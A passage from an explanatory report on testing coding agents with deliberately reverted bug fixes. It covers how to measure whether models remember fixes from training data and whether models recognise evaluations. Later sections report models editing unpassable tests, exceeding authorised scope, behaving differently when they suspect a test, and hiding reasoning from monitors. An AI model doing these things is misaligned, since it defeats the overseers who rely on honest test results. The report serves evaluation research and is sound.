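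To find out which versions were in The Stack v2, the researchers used a compressed index of the collection. The index divides each file into consecutive stretches of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores a fingerprint of each. Any 99-character passage from the file must contain at least one complete stretch, so when a statement was shorter than that, the researchers included code from either side to reach 99 characters.

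For each pair, they also calculated how probable several models found the two versions. One of their measures, the geometric mean, is close to the score above but averages over tokens, so a longer statement is not at a disadvantage. The last three columns show how often each model preferred the fix by this measure:

| Version in The Stack v2 | Share of pairs | StarCoder2-7B | Mellum-4B | SmolLM3 |
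|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 67% | 57% | 57% | 56% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 62% | 64% | 54% |
| Both | 13% | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 44% | 47% | 44% |

The fix was present without the bug about twice as often as the reverse, as expected if fixes persist. Bugs present without their fixes had lasted an average of 14,152 commits, compared with 6,169 for the whole set. Long-lived bugs had more time to spread to other projects.

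Exposure to the fix made little difference. Compared with pairs where neither version was in the training data, it raised the preference for the fix by five percentage points in StarCoder2-7B and seven in Mellum-4B, and lowered it by two in SmolLM3. Exposure to the bug shifted the preference towards the bug by 10 to 13 points. These comparisons involve different bugs, so exposure may not explain all of the difference.

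The models' preference also depended on the type of bug. When the fix changed a number, Mellum-4B preferred the fix in 87 of 118 cases where only the fix was in the training data, but in 56 of 158 where only the bug was. When the fix changed an operator, such as a plus sign, all the models preferred the fix, whichever version was in the data.

Another measure compares the least likely token in each version. It favoured the fix in every group, but in StarCoder2-7B it did so more often when only the bug was present (78%) than when only the fix was (68%). Memory of the fix would produce the opposite pattern. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the measure reflects something about correct code in general.

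### Why models often write the bug

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also gave each model the code before the statement and had it write five continuations. In every group, the models reproduced the exact buggy statement more often than the fix. This tendency was strongest when only the bug was in the training data, and having only the fix in the data did little to reduce it.

The researchers suggest that these bugs look natural because programmers wrote them and they got past testing and perhaps review. Length may also contribute, since the fixes tend to be longer. As an invented example, suppose a fix has 12 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.80, and the bug has 8 tokens with a geometric mean of 0.78. The fix has the higher average, but the probability of writing it in full is 0.80<sup>12</sup>, about 7%, compared with 0.78<sup>8</sup>, about 14%, for the bug.

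### Whether a revert stands out

A revert stands out to a model as a change from the original only if the model was trained on the fix, remembers it and therefore assigns the old line a low probability. The Stack v2 contained the fix for only 27% of the bug-fix pairs. When it contained the fix but not the bug, StarCoder2-7B still preferred the buggy statement 38% of the time. For bugs like these, a builder can't assume that a revert will look suspicious just because the fix is public.

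The 27% figure is uncertain because a 50-character match may leave out the part of the statement that the fix changed, and renamed variables nearby can make a statement count as absent even if the model was trained on it. The index also cannot show whether a model was trained on an issue thread or advisory about a bug.

Newer models may also recognise more reverts than the models in the study, which have at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are small. Pull requests made up only about 2% to 3% of the distinct tokens in StarCoder2's data. They make up a much larger share of the NVIDIA recipe, which also includes commit histories that show whether the buggy or the fixed version came first. Models may also be more likely to remember the fixes for famous bugs, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the Django fix.

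A model that writes the bug when it sees only the preceding code may still recognise it as a bug when it reads the whole file. Similarly, some models in the experiment by Sun and colleagues could identify the vulnerabilities they had just written.

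## Testing whether a model remembers a given bug

A builder who can't search a model's training data has to use the model's behaviour to infer what it remembers. Some tests need the probability that the model assigns to each token, which usually requires a copy of the model. Others need only its written answers, and one relies mainly on the project's public history. Some of these tests measure contamination and others memorization.

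### Likelihood and 5-gram accuracy

In 2024, Ramos and colleagues tested nine open models on the repaired version of each file in five bug collections. For comparison, they used 250 Java and 250 Python files from 2024 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, excluding projects that overlapped with older code.

Their first measure was negative log-likelihood (NLL), which shows how poorly a model predicts a text on average:

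NLL = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

An NLL of 0 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. A value of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% per token, and 0.85 to 43%.

The second measure was 5-gram accuracy. At evenly spaced points in a file, the model receives the preceding text and has to produce the next five tokens exactly. These are some of the results for Java:

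| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new code | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| codegen-multi | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because models from different families tokenize text differently. The comparison with new code is essential, because models got about half of the new code's 5-grams right from common Java patterns alone. The measure can also count a correct answer as wrong, as it did when Llama 3.1 70B put a line break inside `__init__(self,`.

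A low NLL on a repaired file does not show that the model remembers the repair. The faulty and repaired versions usually differ by a few lines, so a model trained only on the faulty version would have almost as low an NLL on the repaired one, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge. Well-known projects may also be easier to predict than new ones for reasons unrelated to memory.

Wu and colleagues tested how well four probability-based measures detect individual fixes in a model's training data. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen fix from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Most results were close to 0.5. One measure, which compares the model's score with another model's, reached 0.96 at detecting whole projects from SWE-bench Verified in StarCoder2's training data, but only 0.45 at detecting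 the individual fixes. Token probabilities can therefore help a builder detect whether a model was trained on a project, but they are little help in detecting whether it was trained on the fix for a particular bug.

### Whether newer models remember less

Ramos and colleagues concluded that newer models trained on more data, such as Llama 3.1, show less memorization. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, relied on this conclusion to defend their Defects4J results for a system that assigns more agents to harder bugs. They also argued that models retrieving the answers should repair nearly every bug, whereas their best repair rate was 32.5%. In addition, their system beat fixed teams of agents at every level of difficulty, which they would not expect if the models were recalling the fixes.

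The original evidence is weaker than this use of it suggests. Llama 3.1 70B predicted Defects4J only slightly better than GitBug-Java, a collection of recent bugs, with an NLL 1.27 times lower. But 39% to 61% of GitBug-Java's projects were in The Stack, depending on the version, so the comparison is not clean. The model's NLL was almost twice as high on the new Java code as on Defects4J. That gap is still large, though smaller than codegen-multi's, which was more than fivefold. *ASAD* also used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models that Ramos and colleagues did not test.

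A model that remembered and used every fix would repair more than 32.5% of the bugs, but a model could reach that rate by remembering a tenth of the fixes and working out its other repairs. The adaptive team's improvement over fixed teams doesn't show whether the model remembers fixes either, because memory could help both systems. The improvement also wasn't fully consistent, since a fixed team repaired 32.6% of the medium-difficulty bugs in Defects4J and the adaptive team repaired 31.3%.

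Newer models may well recite less of Defects4J on average than codegen-multi did, but a builder still cannot assume that they don't remember a particular bug. Questioning more recent models has produced clear examples of recall.

### Asking the model for the fix

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in early 2026, using GPT-5 as the questioner. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details out of the model being tested. It could change the instructions, reword its questions or write the first words of the model's answer.

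After each turn, a judging model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". When the evidence was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

Gemini 3 Flash needed the least help. It was given only the benchmark's name and the task number for the Django username bug, and was asked for the task text and fix word for word. It reproduced both changed lines, the file path and the line numbers. It seems to have remembered the bug report less accurately. Its version of the report proposed a pattern starting with `^`, as in the final fix, whereas Grosse had proposed one starting with `\A`.

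GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a description, which noted that Django's login code shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. It answered with the condition from the real fix:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The first half of this condition follows from the hint, so the second half, about the password, is better evidence of memory. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. The developers added it after some lines that look for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put it before those lines, where it would reject every login that uses another name. A model can evidently recall the text of a fix without being able to apply it correctly.

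Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method for a bug in Astropy and quoted a comment word for word, along with the four lines of code below it. The question had mentioned only the general subject, so this is strong evidence of memorization. However, the fix consisted of deleting that comment and code, so the model may have learned them from any copy of Astropy that predates the fix. The answer shows that the model remembered the old code and associated it with this issue, but it is weaker evidence that the model saw the fix itself in training.

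OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the examples show that recall happens but not how often. The same procedure found rarer and milder cases of recall in SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word for word.

This kind of test can overstate or understate what a model remembers. A questioner that has the answer may leak it over 15 turns, which is why OpenAI added a second judge. A model may also fail to recite something that would still influence its work. The task numbers are specific to SWE-bench, and an agent that finds a reverted bug in an ordinary folder won't have one. A builder's questions should therefore contain only what the agent will be able to see, such as the project's name and the surrounding code.

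### Naming the faulty file

A simpler test gives the model a bug report, without the code or a list of the project's files, and asks which file has to change. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam used it on SWE-bench Verified in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). According to Wu and colleagues, several leading models named the right file with high accuracy.

The answer is short and easy to score automatically, but a model may be able to produce it just from knowing the project. The Django report mentions `UsernameValidator`, and a developer who knows that Django keeps its login code in `django/contrib/auth` could guess that the file is `validators.py`. A builder can check for this by asking the same question about bugs that appeared in the same project after the training cutoff. If the model does equally well on those, its success with the old bugs isn't evidence that it remembers them.

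### Exact matches and altered code

Another option is to have the model repair the bug and compare the result with the reference fix. Wu and colleagues consider this unreliable. A model can match the fix through ordinary skill, as with the Django bug, or it may remember the idea behind the fix but write it differently. An agent's final change also depends on many intermediate steps, so an exact match is less likely even if the agent started from memory.

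A model's fix that matches the original is stronger evidence of memorization if the code was altered first. In *Demystifying Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025), Kong, Xie and Liu heavily changed the code around bugs from Defects4J and checked whether models still produced the original fix. If the original fix no longer suits the changed code, a model that writes it anyway is probably reproducing it from memory.

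The Django bug can illustrate this. Suppose the builder removes the hyphen from the characters that a username may contain, and describes the new rule in the task:

```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+]+$'         # altered code with the bug
regex = r'^[\w.@+]+\Z'        # correct repair of the altered code
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'       # the real fix from Django
```

If a model writes the third line, it has restored a hyphen that appears nowhere in the altered code, which is evidence that it memorized the original. If it writes the second line, it may have worked out the repair, or it may have remembered the `\Z` and adapted it, so the lack of a match with the original is only weak evidence against memorization.

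### BenchChecker

Wu and colleagues developed BenchChecker for models that return only text. It tests whether the model's training data included the project, then checks the project's public history for whether the fix was in the code at the training cutoff. It flags a bug as contaminated if both are true.

The first stage looks for words that the model could hardly produce unless it had seen the project:

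1. It finds text that recurs in the project, such as copied blocks of code, licence notices, or words that often appear together. Models are more likely to memorize repeated text.
2. It picks a target word from each piece of text and favours words that few other projects use. A common word would be easy to guess.
3. It gives more weight to words that are hard to predict from the preceding code. A small model, too small to have memorized much, measures this difficulty.
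4. It gives the tested model the code up to the target word and collects a set of continuations. If any of them contains the exact word, the query counts as a hit.
5. It calculates how likely so many hits would be if the project had not been in the training data.

The last step uses the binomial distribution. If there are *n* queries and the model would guess each word with probability *P*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of at least *k* hits is

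p = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>n</sup> C(n, i) × P<sub>0</sub><sup>i</sup> × (1 − P<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n−i</sup>

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *n*. Suppose a model gets 6 hits in 20 queries and the base rate *P*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, so that guessing would produce two hits on average:

| Number of hits | Probability from guessing |
|---|---:|
| 6 | 0.0089 |
| 7 | 0.0020 |
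| 8 or more | 0.0004 |
| **6 or more** | **0.0113** |

A model that had not seen the project would do this well about once in 90 attempts. This result depends heavily on the base rate. Wu and colleagues found that 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, which is more repetitive. At the Python rate, the same six hits give a p-value of about 0.004, which is strong evidence that the model has seen the project. At the Java rate, the p-value is about 0.20, which is no real evidence. The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, which is only roughly true for code from a single project. BenchChecker removes near-duplicate queries to reduce this problem. It also gives more weight to hits on rare, hard-to-predict words, so its calculation is more complex than this example.

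The second stage takes the last version of the project before the training cutoff and looks for the fix:

1. It removes comments from the fix and puts all the code into a standard format. This takes care of differences such as Django's switch from single to double quotation marks.
2. It finds the corresponding place in the later version.
3. It compares the two line by line, using a model that measures how similar pieces of code are. If every line of the fix has a close enough counterpart, the fix is present.
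4. If the comparison is inconclusive, it inserts the later code into the old faulty version and runs the bug's tests. If they all pass, the later version contains an equivalent fix.

Wu and colleagues evaluated the method on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, using The Stack v2 to determine which fixes the models had seen. The method had an AUC of around 0.9 and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the clean bugs. The StarCoder and CodeGen2 papers came out in May 2023, four months before the date of the archive behind The Stack v2, so the labels cannot be exact for those two models. The results for StarCoder2 are more reliable, and they were similar to those for the other two.

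BenchChecker misses some of a model's exposure to fixes. Roughly 10% of the fixes in the Java collections, and about 3% in Python, were in The Stack v2 but no longer in the project's latest version, often because the dataset included an older copy. The method also doesn't check for fixes that a model learned from issue threads. For models trained on full commit histories, Wu and colleagues recommend excluding every bug from any project that the first stage detects. In their study, the first stage detected every project in both benchmarks for every closed model, so applying this rule to those models would leave no tasks.

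The first stage always gave the same answer, so the result for each bug depended entirely on the second stage, which doesn't query the model. Two models with the same cutoff therefore get the same list of contaminated bugs, however much each remembers. BenchChecker estimates contamination, and a builder who wants to measure memorization also has to query the model.

### Leaderboard scores after filtering

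Wu and colleagues recalculated public leaderboard scores using only the tasks that BenchChecker classified as clean. They report that scores dropped by about 40% for models released in 2023 and about 5% for models released in 2025, and take this as a sign that newer models rely less on memory. These percentages are relative, so a fall from 50% to 40% of tasks solved counts as a 20% drop.

The clean tasks are harder on average, though, so even a model with no memory of any fix would solve a smaller share of them than of the full benchmark. Reviewers had estimated how long each SWE-bench Verified task would take an engineer. They put 26 of the 174 tasks that remained for the leading system, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, at more than an hour (15%), compared with 45 of the original 500 (9%).

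The last column below corrects for this by weighting each model's success rate on clean tasks at each difficulty level by that level's share of the original 500 tasks. Wu and colleagues report results by difficulty but do not adjust the overall scores this way.

| Model and release date | All tasks solved | Clean tasks solved | Reported drop | Drop adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
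| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7, February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 10% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 2% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 6% |

The downward trend remains after the adjustment, but differences in difficulty account for most of Doubao-Seed's drop. The 5% figure also comes from the model with the smallest drop. GPT-5, which came out later, dropped about twice as much.

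The adjustment may not remove every difference. Most SWE-bench fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all the models have later cutoffs. A task usually counts as clean because developers have since removed or rewritten the fix, so these bugs may be in code that changes often and is harder to understand. The models may also have learned the original fixes from older copies or pull requests. A model that solves almost every task also has less room to drop, whether or not it remembers anything.

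Wu and colleagues also conclude that memory matters more for harder bugs, because the ten leading systems all dropped by more than 20% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours. This group has at most 25 clean tasks. Doubao-Seed's system solved 9 of its 25, a drop of 20.4%, but the drop would have been 12% if it had solved one more.

### Recall during ordinary work

What a model recalls when asked can differ from what it recalls while working on a task. A question such as "what was the fix for this bug?" prompts the model to recall the fix, whereas an agent with a task has files to read and tests to run, and may never connect the code with a fix it could recite.

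GPT-5.2 recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter in its reasoning while solving a task, although nobody had asked about Django's releases. The task was one of 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible and that GPT-5.2 solved. Reading the reasoning is a direct way to catch this kind of recall, but a model can use what it remembers without writing it down.

In other cases, exposure to a fix did not help. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that BenchChecker had flagged as contaminated but that all ten leading systems failed. In 16 of them, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. One of these, a Django task, needed a single new line in the function `_get_timezone_name`, but the system using Doubao-Seed rewrote a different function. In eight others, the agents fixed only part of the bug.

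Success is not a reliable sign of memory either. All ten systems solved 61 tasks that BenchChecker classified as clean. In 35 of these, the description included a specific case that triggered the bug, and in 21 it hinted at the solution.

Paina and colleagues looked for signs that models find bugs by remembering their fixes. They used PROBE's collection of bugs that maintainers fixed between January 2025 and July 2026. If a model's training data ends partway through this period, it may include the earlier fixes but not the later ones. A model that relies on memory should then find more of the bugs fixed earlier.

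The researchers ranked each project's bugs by the date of the fix, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ranks of the bugs that an agent found with the ranks expected if it had found the same number at random in each project:

D = the largest value of |F<sub>found</sub>(r) − F<sub>expected</sub>(r)|

Here F(r) is the share of bugs with a rank of at most *r*. To see how large D would be by chance, they shuffled the labels "found" and "not found" within each project 100,000 times.

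In 27 runs of nine models, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found noticeably more of the earlier-fixed bugs (D = 0.076, p = 0.008). This D means that, at some point in the ranking, the model's share of found bugs was 7.6 percentage points above the expected share. With 27 tests, one or two p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, DeepSeek's p-value was 0.204 and all the others were 1.

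The test could not have detected memory equally well in every model. Its power depends on how much of the 18-month period falls before the training cutoff:

| Model | Published cutoff | What the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | Very little, since almost all the fixes came later |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | A difference between earlier and later fixes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | The same |
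| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol | 16 February 2026 | The same |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | Possibly nothing, since the training data may cover the whole period |

Claude Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, but Paina and colleagues report no test result for it.

The useful evidence comes from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models. None of them showed a higher success rate on bugs that were fixed earlier, so memory probably contributed little to their overall results. The test could still miss a few remembered bugs among the 129 to 512 that these models found in each run. Comparing success rates just before and after each model's own cutoff might detect a smaller effect than this test, which checks for any shift in the ranking.

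These results do not contradict OpenAI's. The bugs in PROBE were recent, and the agents had to search whole projects without being told what to look for. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models directly about the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which are older and much discussed.

### A screening protocol

A builder can combine these tests into a routine for each reverted bug and each model:

1. **Date the bug.** Record when the report and the fix became public, and whether the fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. If the developer publishes no cutoff, use the model's release date.
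2. **Choose control bugs.** Take several bugs from the same project whose reports and fixes appeared after the cutoff. Match them to the old bug in type, length and difficulty. Search older code for the repaired lines, because new code is often copied. Among 580 projects created after the published cutoffs of three models, BenchChecker found signs of memorization in 68 to 82, depending on the model.
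3. **Choose a marker before asking anything.** This should be a detail of the fix that nobody could work out from the code or the report, such as the wording of a comment or the name of a new function. For the Django bug, `\Z` is a poor marker because it is the natural repair. The number of the original report would be better.
4. **Question the model.** Use new conversations without internet access or other tools. Start with the project's name and the surrounding code, then add the symptom, and finally the full report. At each stage, ask for the faulty file, the fix and the marker. Do not reveal the fix or a benchmark's task number. Ask about the control bugs in the same way.
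5. **Alter the code.** Change a detail so that the original fix is no longer correct, and have the model repair the bug. Check whether it restores the original detail.
6. **Run the real task.** Search the agent's log for knowledge that it could not have got from the files, such as a later version number or the name of a function that does not exist yet. Do the same for the control bugs.

If token probabilities are available, the builder can also compare those of the faulty and fixed lines, but should give the result less weight than the results of the other steps.

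An exact match with a good marker is enough to treat the bug as remembered, if nothing in the prompt revealed the marker. Answers that a model could guess, such as the name of the faulty file, are informative only across a group of bugs. Suppose a model names the right file for 6 of 20 old bugs and 2 of 20 controls. Treating the controls' rate of 0.1 as exact gives the p-value of 0.011 from the earlier example. But 20 controls are too few to establish that rate, and Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.12. The builder needs more controls before concluding that the model remembers the old bugs.

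Passing all the steps does not prove that a model has never seen a bug. If the fix was public before the training cutoff, the builder should record the bug as "exposure possible, no recall found" and report its results separately from those for the controls.

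## Whether recognising a bug makes a model suspect a test

A model that remembers a fix will not necessarily suspect a test when it comes across the old bug. With the Django username bug, suspicion would change an agent's behaviour only after four steps:

1. The model knows that Django's username pattern ends in `\Z`.
2. It notices that the pattern in this copy ends in a dollar sign.
3. It infers that somebody removed the fix on purpose.
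4. It behaves differently because of that inference.

No published study appears to have tested this chain on reverted bugs. There is good evidence that models remember some fixes. It is less certain that they notice when a fix is missing, since Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models often prefer the buggy line even when their training data included the fix. The evidence on the last two steps comes from research on whether models recognise tests in general and how they respond when they do.

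### What GPT-5.2 inferred from an old copy of Django

OpenAI published a short extract from GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for `django__django-14725`, the SWE-bench task whose hidden tests required the `edit_only` parameter. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter and dated it to about Django 4.1 or 4.2. It identified its copy of Django as a development version of 4.1 from 2022 and reasoned that "the code might be before introduction". It then went ahead, expecting hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

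The extract shows that GPT-5.2 remembered Django's release notes and compared them with the copy it had. It seems to have guessed from the date that the parameter was missing, since it does not mention looking for the parameter.

GPT-5.2 attributed the missing parameter to an old copy of the code, not to someone removing it. This was correct, because SWE-bench uses pre-fix snapshots. The model did expect a test, but nothing in the extract connects that expectation with the missing parameter. The expectation could have come from the wording of the task or general knowledge of coding benchmarks.

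Memory probably helped GPT-5.2 solve the task. But it used what it remembered to pass the tests, which is different from changing its behaviour because it suspected a planted flaw. The missing code was also a new feature, not a bug fix, so the extract is only partly comparable to a reverted bug.

### Innocent explanations for a missing fix

A model that notices the dollar sign could explain it in several ordinary ways:

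- The copy is old, and nobody has updated it.
- It comes from an outdated fork, a separately maintained copy whose owners never adopted the fix.
- A developer brought the bug back by accident, for example while combining two sets of changes.
- The model remembers the fix or its date wrongly.

In a pre-fix snapshot, the age of the copy fully explains the bug. Django 4.2 came out four years after the fix, so a bug in a copy of that version needs a less common explanation, such as an accidental regression. An accidental regression would normally make Django's two username tests fail, so this explanation is less convincing if the builder has removed those tests.

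A pre-fix snapshot should therefore arouse less suspicion of tampering than an old bug in a version released after its fix. This is reasoning, and no study has tested it. Bayes' rule shows how the argument works:

odds of tampering after seeing the bug = odds before × P(bug | tampering) / P(bug | no tampering)

In a pre-fix snapshot, both probabilities are close to 1, because every copy from that date has the bug. Seeing it leaves the odds unchanged. For Django 4.2, suppose the model starts with a 1% suspicion that someone has tampered with the copy, and that someone who did would choose this particular bug one time in 50. These numbers are invented. The result then depends on how many untouched copies of Django 4.2 have the bug anyway:

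| Untouched copies with the bug | Ratio of the two probabilities | Chance of tampering after seeing the bug |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 67% |

A model that is sure someone tampered with the code need not conclude that it is in a test, because an attacker could also restore an old vulnerability. If the model suspected an attack, it might raise an alarm that it wouldn't raise over an ordinary bug.

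A model given a pre-fix snapshot may recognise the task as a benchmark even if it finds nothing suspicious about the bug. Well-known benchmarks use such snapshots, and a request to repair a years-old development version of Django is unusual in everyday work.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers measure it in two main ways. One is to count how often a model mentions being tested, which misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. The other is to show the model a transcript of a session and ask whether it came from a test, but this probably overstates what the model would notice unprompted.

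*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the second method with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUC for telling the two apart (guessing scores 0.5) ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks.

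The transcripts included 19 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which are the closest thing to reverted bugs in any of these studies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified most of them as tests whichever question they got, but GPT-5.4's answer depended on the question. It chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time when asked whether the session came from a benchmark or from real use, but almost always chose the practical task when asked whether the purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The results do not show whether any model recognised the individual bugs or only the style of the task.

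Models also often mistake real work for a test. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions. On average, they labelled 41% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as tests, 53% of those with GPT models and 60% of those with Gemini models. When a model labels a task as a test, the builder needs to know how often it does the same for ordinary work.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by its surroundings. The researchers summarised tasks from real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They reran these tasks in a simulation built on Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and invents the results of the other model's commands. They then showed models a real and a simulated session and asked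 which was the test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance.

The same simulation was much less convincing when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Models often cited the high stakes as the reason for their suspicion. When it could reason before answering, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a reason for builders to place reverted bugs in routine work. It does not show that the bug itself would avoid suspicion, because Souly and colleagues did not plant any bugs.

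AI companies report similar measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicion significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also found significant awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always voice.

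Written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to whether a model suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats a similar ability as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A log that doesn't mention a planted bug is therefore only weak evidence that the agent suspected nothing.

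### Whether realism changes behaviour

If suspicion affects how models behave, making a test more realistic should change what they do. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tried this with tasks that involved real bugs. In five scenarios, the target model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. The researchers counted how often the model cheated, for example by editing that test.

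In the basic version, Petri's auditor invented the whole project. In the realistic version, the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code, including a genuine bug from the plotting library Matplotlib. A judge model compared each test with a real coding session and chose the one that looked more realistic. It chose the test in 4.6% of comparisons in the basic version and 32.8% in the realistic one. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

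Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate in both versions, which suggests that realism had little effect on its behaviour. But the judge still identified the test about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

They also examined the judge's reasons in one scenario. Real materials made the judge much less likely to call a test "too clean", and it also cited an unrealistic user or artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent command results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to keep track of. A real repository with a reverted fix avoids these inconsistencies if the agent's commands actually run.

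Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the auditor revise each of its actions with feedback from a copy of the tested model. They also scored how much concerning behaviour each test brought out:

| Tested model | Comparisons won before | Comparisons won after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
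| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The revisions also changed the scenarios, so these shifts don't measure suspicion alone. The requests became subtler and built up more gradually, which made Sonnet 4.6 more likely to go along with harmful ones. GPT-5.5's original score came mostly from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, which the revised scenarios no longer provoked.

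Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran models inside real coding tools such as Claude Code. This made the tests look more realistic, but the models mentioned being tested about as often as before. The researchers say that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. They also cite work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero.

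Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing the patterns associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. So the last step in the chain, from suspecting a test to behaving differently, can happen, although none of these experiments involved a reverted bug.

### What suspicion does to a result

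In a repair test, remembering the fix can inflate a model's score even if the model doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. The model already knows it is supposed to fix a bug, so suspecting a test has little further effect on its score unless it deliberately underperforms.

Suspicion matters more in a test of bug finding, because an agent that believes somebody planted a bug has a reason to keep searching when it would otherwise have stopped.

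In a test of conduct, a model that suspects a test may behave well to make a good impression, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so even the direction of the error is unknown. OpenAI points out that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly which behaviour earns the reward. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reconstruction of a real incident involving OpenAI's agents, the model GLM 5.2 decided that it was in an artificial test of its abilities, which encouraged it to try solutions outside the limits of its task. The researchers do not consider such awareness the main cause of the behaviour they observed.

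Suppose an agent reports a planted flaw in 70% of runs, and the builder wants to know how often it does so when it suspects nothing. If the reporting rate in the suspicious runs is unknown, simple arithmetic gives only a range for the others:

| Share of runs in which the agent suspects a test | Possible reporting rate in the other runs |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 67% to 78% |
| 30% | 57% to 100% |
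| 50% | 40% to 100% |

The builder does not know the share of suspicious runs either. Spoken suspicion sets a minimum, which may be far too low.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for leaving out Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations of crime. The model's output had often identified these scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

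A good result is also open to doubt if the model may have suspected a test. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference may well be a real improvement, but the Astra system card cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

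### How to test reverted bugs directly

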